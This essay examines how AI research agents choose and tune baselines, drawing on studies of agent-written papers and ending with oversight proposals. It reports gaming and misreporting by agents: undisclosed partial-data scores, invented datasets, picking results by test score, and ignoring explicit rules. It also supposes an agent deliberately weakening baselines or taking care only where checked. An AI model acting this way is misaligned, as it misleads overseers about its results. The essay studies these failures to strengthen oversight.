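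These two numbers measure different things, because Sonnet 5 used the audit score to guide its search, while Anthropic's production training had to serve many purposes besides these ten failures. Sonnet 5's 65% is the highest of more than 50 validation scores. A method tuned to one audit may score almost as high on it as much broader training does. The auditor invents its scenarios, so Sonnet 5 could not prepare for a fixed list of questions, but the audit still measures the same ten behaviours that guided the search. A second audit, with a different judge and failures that Sonnet 5 had not worked on, would show how much of the alignment training it had matched.

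To limit easy gains, Chen and colleagues rejected solutions that made any of the ten failures significantly worse, led the model to notice more often that it was being tested, or made it refuse more harmless requests. Similar experiments on two open models show why the last rule matters. On a model with 32 billion weights, the best accepted method scored 21.6%, while a method that refused too much scored 48.0%. The refusal check is also noisy, so selection can favor methods that passed it by chance. The winner on a 72-billion-weight model passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale.

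The winning solution for Opus 4.8 used about 2,400 training examples. Chen and colleagues compare this with two published training procedures for other models, which used roughly 300,000 and over 1.4 million preference comparisons. In its summary, Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The larger procedures target much more than ten failures, and the early version of Opus 4.8 had already had some alignment training, so neither ratio compares two ways of doing the same job. Chen and colleagues caution that the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

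### Two versions of the paper

Anthropic's version of the paper and the preprint, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, report the same main results in different words. The preprint drops "Reliably" from the title and limits the claim to well-characterized failures. Its abstract says "largely preserving" general capability instead of "preserving" when describing the agents' methods, and calls the human proposals "one-shot methods" instead of "methods". In each case the preprint is more accurate, because instruction-following dropped and the people in the human arm did not revise their methods. Anthropic's public summary keeps the stronger claim that the agents' fixes worked "without degrading capabilities".

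## When an AI agent chooses and tunes the comparison itself

In both of Anthropic's studies, people chose the baselines for the agents' methods. In other systems, agents run the whole experiment: they choose the baselines, obtain or write the code, tune it and report the scores. None of the studies below measured how much effort these agents put into their baselines. The available evidence comes from expert reviews of agent-written papers and from experiments on related choices.

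### What expert reviewers found

*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that goes from idea to finished paper without human help. One agent writes a proposal that names the hypothesis and the baselines, a second turns it into a list of experiments, and others run the experiments and write the paper. The list has a separate category for baseline experiments, which come before the tests of the new method. This makes it likely that the agents run the baselines, but not that they tune them. In its first public run, FARS produced 166 machine learning papers in 417 hours, for about $1,120 each.

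Fifty-five volunteers wrote 282 reviews of 140 of these papers. They were instructed to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw results. The average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 is the threshold for acceptance. A language model then sorted the criticisms into categories.

| Criticism | Share of reviews |
|---|---|
| Any weakness in the experiments | 92.9% |
| Too few datasets or domains | 46.8% |
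| Missing ablations | 31.9% |
| Weak baselines | 30.1% |
| Designs that bias the outcome | 22.7% |
| Methods or baselines that don't exist or don't match the code | 7.8% |

The 30.1% figure is based on reviewers' complaints. A reviewer may call a baseline weak because a better method exists or because its settings were poor, and the published categories don't separate the two. The complaints also don't establish how much higher a better baseline would have scored. Tang and colleagues give no matching figure for papers written by people, so the 30.1% can't show that agents choose worse baselines than people do. McGreivy and Hakim found weak baselines in 79% of the human-written papers they checked, but they applied fixed rules to a single field.

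The category for biased designs includes comparisons with unequal computing power or data. It also includes leaked test data, cherry-picked seeds and suppressed results, so the share of reviews with complaints about unequal effort is probably well below 22.7%.

The last category in the table is the smallest but has the most serious faults. In some cases, the paper describes one model while the code runs another. Tuning can't fix such a comparison, and readers can't detect the problem from the paper alone. Reviewers treated 20 of the 22 cases as formal violations.

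Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) obtained fewer but much more detailed reviews. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model use, plus GPU credits. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's paper, knowing that an agent had written it, and both reviewers recommended rejection.

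The first question was how to detect, without correct labels, that a model for tabular data has become less accurate because the data has changed. The agent's detector beat two published ones, D3M and Detectron, on artificially altered data. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, asked why the agent had written its own version of D3M when the original code was public, and wanted to see the two versions compared. He also pointed out that the agent had not compared its detector with D3M or Detectron on naturally changed data, where its detector's AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The agent's version of D3M may be as good as the original, but if it isn't, the baseline was weak. In its final self-review, the agent had already criticized the paper for relying on reimplementations instead of released code, but it submitted the paper anyway.

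The second question was whether researchers can control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The agent tested a rival method, which steers the model's activations, with the same training budget, and the result overturned the headline claim of the agent's own paper. The reviewer, David Africa, still wanted a model fine-tuned on general instruction data as a control, which would help show whether the reported patterns were specific to training on personality traits.

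Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and found no significant attempts to misrepresent results. The agents tended to start with attractive claims and drop them when the evidence went against them. The two papers show that an agent may leave an unchecked baseline in its paper and may also run a fair test that its own method loses, but two papers are too few to show how often either happens.

### Which tests an agent picks

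*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented task of sorting strings of coloured shapes. In one experiment, each system chose four of 20 datasets, which ranged from easy to very hard. With the best known score for each dataset provided, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices were from the easiest group, compared with 18.0% without the scores. Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, with or without the scores.

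A preference for easy datasets makes a new method's score look high, but doesn't necessarily make the method look better than its baseline. In the experiment, the best known scores were higher on the easy datasets, which left less room to beat them. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that these systems choose datasets where the baseline is easy to beat.

In one run of Agent Laboratory in the same study, the labels contained enough errors that no legitimate method could be expected to score above 70%, and the system received this limit as the score to compare with. It reported 71% after testing on only part of the data, which it did not disclose in its paper. The one-point excess could be luck, but the two numbers came from different tests. The AI Scientist v2 also used partial or invented datasets in several runs.

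Luo and colleagues also examined how the systems decide which experiment to report. They took five candidate experiments and reversed the order of their test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test score. Both systems still tended to favour candidates with high test scores. If an agent selects its own method this way and runs the baseline once, best-of-N selection inflates only its own method's score.

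These experiments don't show how agents tune baselines, because Luo and colleagues supplied the scores to beat. The systems are also old for this field, and newer agents may behave differently.

### Learning baselines from past papers

An agent could choose baselines by looking up what earlier researchers used. In *AgentExpt*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) automate this with a tool that recommends baselines and datasets from a short summary of a research idea. They trained it on 108,825 papers from ten AI conferences between 2015 and 2025. On average, its first 20 suggestions include 45% of the baselines a paper actually used.

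This score measures agreement with past practice. If a paper left out the strongest baseline, a tool gets no credit for suggesting it, but does get credit for repeating the paper's weak choice. The tool ranks baselines partly by how many papers used them with a given dataset. Suppose 40 papers compared their recommender with NeuMF on a film dataset and three compared theirs with well-tuned matrix factorization. The count would favour NeuMF, although the re-tests found matrix factorization more accurate. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their tool can reinforce the popularity of established methods and caution that past use is not a judgement of quality. The tool also recommends only which baselines to run, not how to tune them, so it can't prevent mistuning.

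A list of common baselines could help an agent that would otherwise omit a standard method. In recent years, more than 70% of the baselines in the papers studied had already appeared in earlier ones, so such a list covers much of what reviewers will expect. Someone would still need to add the simple methods that the field has neglected.

The tool's own comparison has a baseline problem. The caption of the main results table calls the scores "conservatively estimated". For six of the seven rival methods, the shares of baselines found in the first 10 and first 30 suggestions are almost exactly 0.70 and 1.15 times the share found in the first 20. The same ratios recur for datasets. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, so Li and colleagues seem to have calculated many of the rivals' scores from a single number. Two of the rivals also have identical scores on all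 twelve measures. The tool may well be better than its rivals, but the table is a poor basis for judging by how much.

### The argument for concern

The worry about agents that control their own comparisons rests on four premises:

1. The measured gain depends on how much effort goes into the baseline.
2. An agent that has to find an improvement has a reason to put its effort into its own method.
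3. The resulting imbalance is visible only in code and logs, which readers seldom check.
4. Agents produce more comparisons than people can rerun.

If all four are true, many of the improvements that agents report could be overstated or nonexistent, and few people would notice. An agent might also weaken a baseline deliberately to mislead its overseers, but the argument holds even if all the errors are honest.

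The re-tests in retrieval, recommendation and metric learning support the first premise, but a method far ahead may keep its lead after the baseline improves. In the fluid-equation reruns, a claimed thousandfold speed-up shrank to sevenfold, which is still a large gain. A reader needs to know how the researcher or agent tuned the baseline before accepting a small lead, but this matters less when the lead is larger than any plausible gain from tuning.

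### Does an agent favour its own method?

The second premise is plausible because an agent scored on beating a baseline can raise its score by improving its own method or by weakening the baseline, but only improving its method counts as progress. The agent may also tune only its own method, as Reiter's PhD student did.

Still, an agent's incentive to find a gain depends on its instructions. FARS weakens that incentive by accepting a well-tested negative result as a finished paper, and reviewers praised several papers for such results. An operator can also tell an agent to give each method the same number of trials. An agent hasn't spent months growing attached to its own idea, and its time is cheap. Agents cost $4 an hour in Anthropic's study of ten failures, and at that rate twenty more hours on a baseline would add $80 plus the computing cost.

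But agents may use their resources poorly even when they have plenty. Kirgis and colleagues report that both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so a lack of money doesn't explain the unchecked version of D3M. Both also ignored explicit rules on exploration time and paper length, even though they had acknowledged some of these rules early on. Agents could likewise stop following an instruction to match budgets over several days of work, so the software that runs the experiments should enforce it.

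A simple experiment could test whether an agent tunes a method more when it is presented as new. Researchers would give the agent two unfamiliar methods of similar quality, A and B. In half of the runs they would present A as the new method and B as the baseline, and in the other half they would swap the labels. If A got 40 tuning trials on average as the new method but only eight as the baseline, the label would explain the difference. Repeating the experiment with different instructions would show whether asking the agent for equal effort is enough to remove the difference.

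### Are logs harder or easier to check?

The third premise is true of most readers, but an agent's tuning is easier to check than a person's because the software around the agent can record every run. Researchers may not remember how many settings they tried, and in the sample of language-processing papers from 2018, only 10% gave the number of tuning trials.

Luo and colleagues measured how much such records help a language model judge whether agents' research contains any of four faults, such as choosing results by test score. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, about as good as guessing if half the cases were faulty, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. Because it was still wrong in about a quarter of cases, it can't settle whether a comparison is fair, but it can suggest which comparisons a person should check. Luo and colleagues recommend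 that journals and conferences require logs and code for research that agents have done.

Counting trials is also easier than spotting a subtle fault. FARS tags each computing job with the planned experiment it belongs to, and the plan separates baseline experiments from tests of the new method. Readers should therefore be able to calculate from the records how much computing time the baselines and the new method each received in every FARS paper. Tang and colleagues do not report this figure, which would be the first direct measurement of the imbalance across a large set of agents' papers.

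An agent could give the baseline as many trials as the new method and still tune it poorly. It might run 50 trials with learning rates that are all too high, or with a faulty copy of the baseline. The log would contain the evidence, but an auditor would need to know what good settings look like to recognize it.

### More results than people can review

FARS finished a paper every two and a half hours. Reviewing them took 55 people about three weeks, and 26 papers got no review. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports a similar backlog in optimization theory and the physical sciences. The agents wrote so much within a few weeks that Gusev and Bernal Neira expect a full review to take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, so a backlog is not evidence that the work is bad.

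Many of those results are proofs and theoretical arguments. A comparison between two machine-learning methods is often easier to check, because another program, including an AI agent, can rerun the baseline. The automatic baselines built for 36 scientific tasks needed only half an hour of computing each. The fourth premise therefore holds for human review but is weaker for automated reruns, though large training runs remain expensive to repeat.

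Rerunning a random sample of papers is also enough to estimate how common the problem is. If 30% of a system's papers had a weak baseline, rerunning ten chosen at random would miss the problem less than 3% of the time. Twenty reruns would estimate the rate with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. The sample can't show which of the remaining papers have weak baselines, but readers can use the estimated rate to decide how far to trust them.

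### Errors that survive approval

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain why human review may become less effective even if no agent intends to deceive. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so the errors that remain after training tend to be the ones reviewers don't notice.

Suppose agents produce 100 flawed comparisons. In 50 of them the baseline scores barely above guessing, and in the other 50 it scores three points too low. Reviewers catch 45 of the obvious cases and five of the subtle ones, so 45 of the 50 flawed comparisons they miss are subtle. If developers then train the agents on the reviewers' verdicts, the agents learn to avoid absurdly bad baselines but learn little about slightly bad ones. The papers will look better, and a reviewer who remembers the old failures may trust them too much.

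A large volume of research makes this worse, since hurried reviewers miss more. Agents that run on the same model may also make correlated errors, because they share training data and tendencies. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all seem to support a model's safety but rely on one shared assumption, so all ten fail if it is false. Similarly, ten agents that copy one faulty baseline implementation will report ten gains, and a reader who treats these as independent will be far too confident.

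This part of the argument is a prediction. Bowkis and colleagues concede that many errors in current models' work are relatively easy to catch, and the low ratings for FARS suggest that reviewers are not yet easily impressed. But weak baselines could plausibly be the kind of error Bowkis and colleagues describe, because human reviewers missed them for years in papers written by people.

### Choosing a method and judging a model safe

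The harm from a weak baseline depends on the decision someone bases on the result. Suppose a lab wants to reduce deception in a model, and its agents report the first, second and fourth rows of this table.

| | Deceptive answers under pressure |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 40% |
| Old method, default settings | 20% |
| Old method, tuned | 8% |
| New method | 10% |

The agents correctly report that the new method halves the failure rate of the old one, but the old method is slightly better once tuned. A laboratory that relied on the comparison with this weak baseline would therefore choose the wrong method.

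Now suppose the laboratory considers the model safe enough to release only if its failure rate is below 1%. With the new method, 10% of answers are still deceptive, so the model fails the requirement whether the old method's rate is 20% or 8%. A better baseline would not change the decision. If the new method instead left a rate of 0.1%, the model would meet the requirement even if the old method did equally well.

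Relative measures can blur this distinction. In the scoring used for Anthropic's ten failures, cutting a model's deception rate from 40% to 10% closes 75% of the gap, and so does cutting it from 4% to 1%. But the first model still deceives someone ten times as often as the second.

The remaining failure rate can be wrong for other reasons. Best-of-N inflation or a small test can make it look too low. Even if a model gives no deceptive answers in 300 conversations, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 1%. The test may also leave out the situations that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues stress that researchers can't put an advanced model in a position to do serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on substitutes and judge how far the results carry over, and a well-tuned baseline doesn't help with that judgement.

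The two decisions also differ in how easily people can correct a mistake. If a laboratory chooses the worse of two training methods, it can rerun the comparison later and switch. But Bowkis and colleagues warn that releasing a dangerous model may cause catastrophic harm before anyone finds the error. Weak baselines are therefore mainly a problem for choosing methods. They affect safety indirectly, since a laboratory that keeps picking the wrong method will have worse models to assess.

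### Who should be responsible for the baseline?

One option is for people to choose and tune the baselines before the agents start, as in the weak-to-strong experiment. The agents then can't neglect the baselines, but people's time is expensive. Two researchers working eight hours a day for seven days at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid participants in its later study, would cost $16,800, nearly as much as the $18,000 spent on the agents' entire search. The baselines also stop improving when the agents start, so in a long search, far more effort can go into the agents' methods than into the baselines. This option suits a problem that many agents will work on for a long time, because they can all use the same baselines. It would be far too expensive for 166 papers on 67 topics.

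A second agent could tune the baseline and be rewarded when the baseline wins. This would roughly double the amount of tuning, but it addresses the second premise because each method would have an agent with a reason to improve it. The baseline's agent must be able to run experiments, not just criticize, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested mostly responded to AI reviewers' many criticisms by adding caveats.

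The reward may lead the second agent to exploit the scoring program or select lucky seeds, so both agents' final choices need a test that neither has seen. Someone must also decide beforehand which changes are allowed, or the second agent could add the new method's main idea to the old method and claim a tie. If both agents run on the same model, they may overlook the same good settings. Using a different model for the baseline would reduce this risk, though models from different companies also learn from much of the same literature.

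The easiest first step is to match and report tuning budgets. Recording the trials takes almost no effort, and matching them takes at most as much compute as tuning the new method did. But a budget doesn't measure the quality of a search, as the MovieLens re-test showed. An agent may also already know good settings for the old method but not for its new idea, in which case equal numbers of trials favour the baseline. Reports should therefore include the search ranges and every score as well as the budgets.

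Finally, an outside party could rerun the comparison. This gives the most independent result and can uncover faulty code as well as poor tuning, but it is slow and can be very expensive, as AlgoPerf's scoring showed. Repeating an average FARS paper in full might cost about as much as the original, which cost $1,120, and rerunning only the baseline should cost less. Outsiders can also mistune the new method, as nearly happened in the re-test of the recommender DGCF.

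These options work better together. For routine results, the software can enforce equal budgets and publish the logs, while an outside party reruns a random sample. The sample should stay secret until the papers are finished, so that an agent can't be careful only on the papers that will be checked. If a result would change how a laboratory trains its main models, a second agent should first improve the baseline, and an outside party should then test both methods on new data. These extra checks cost little compared with training a large model by the wrong method.
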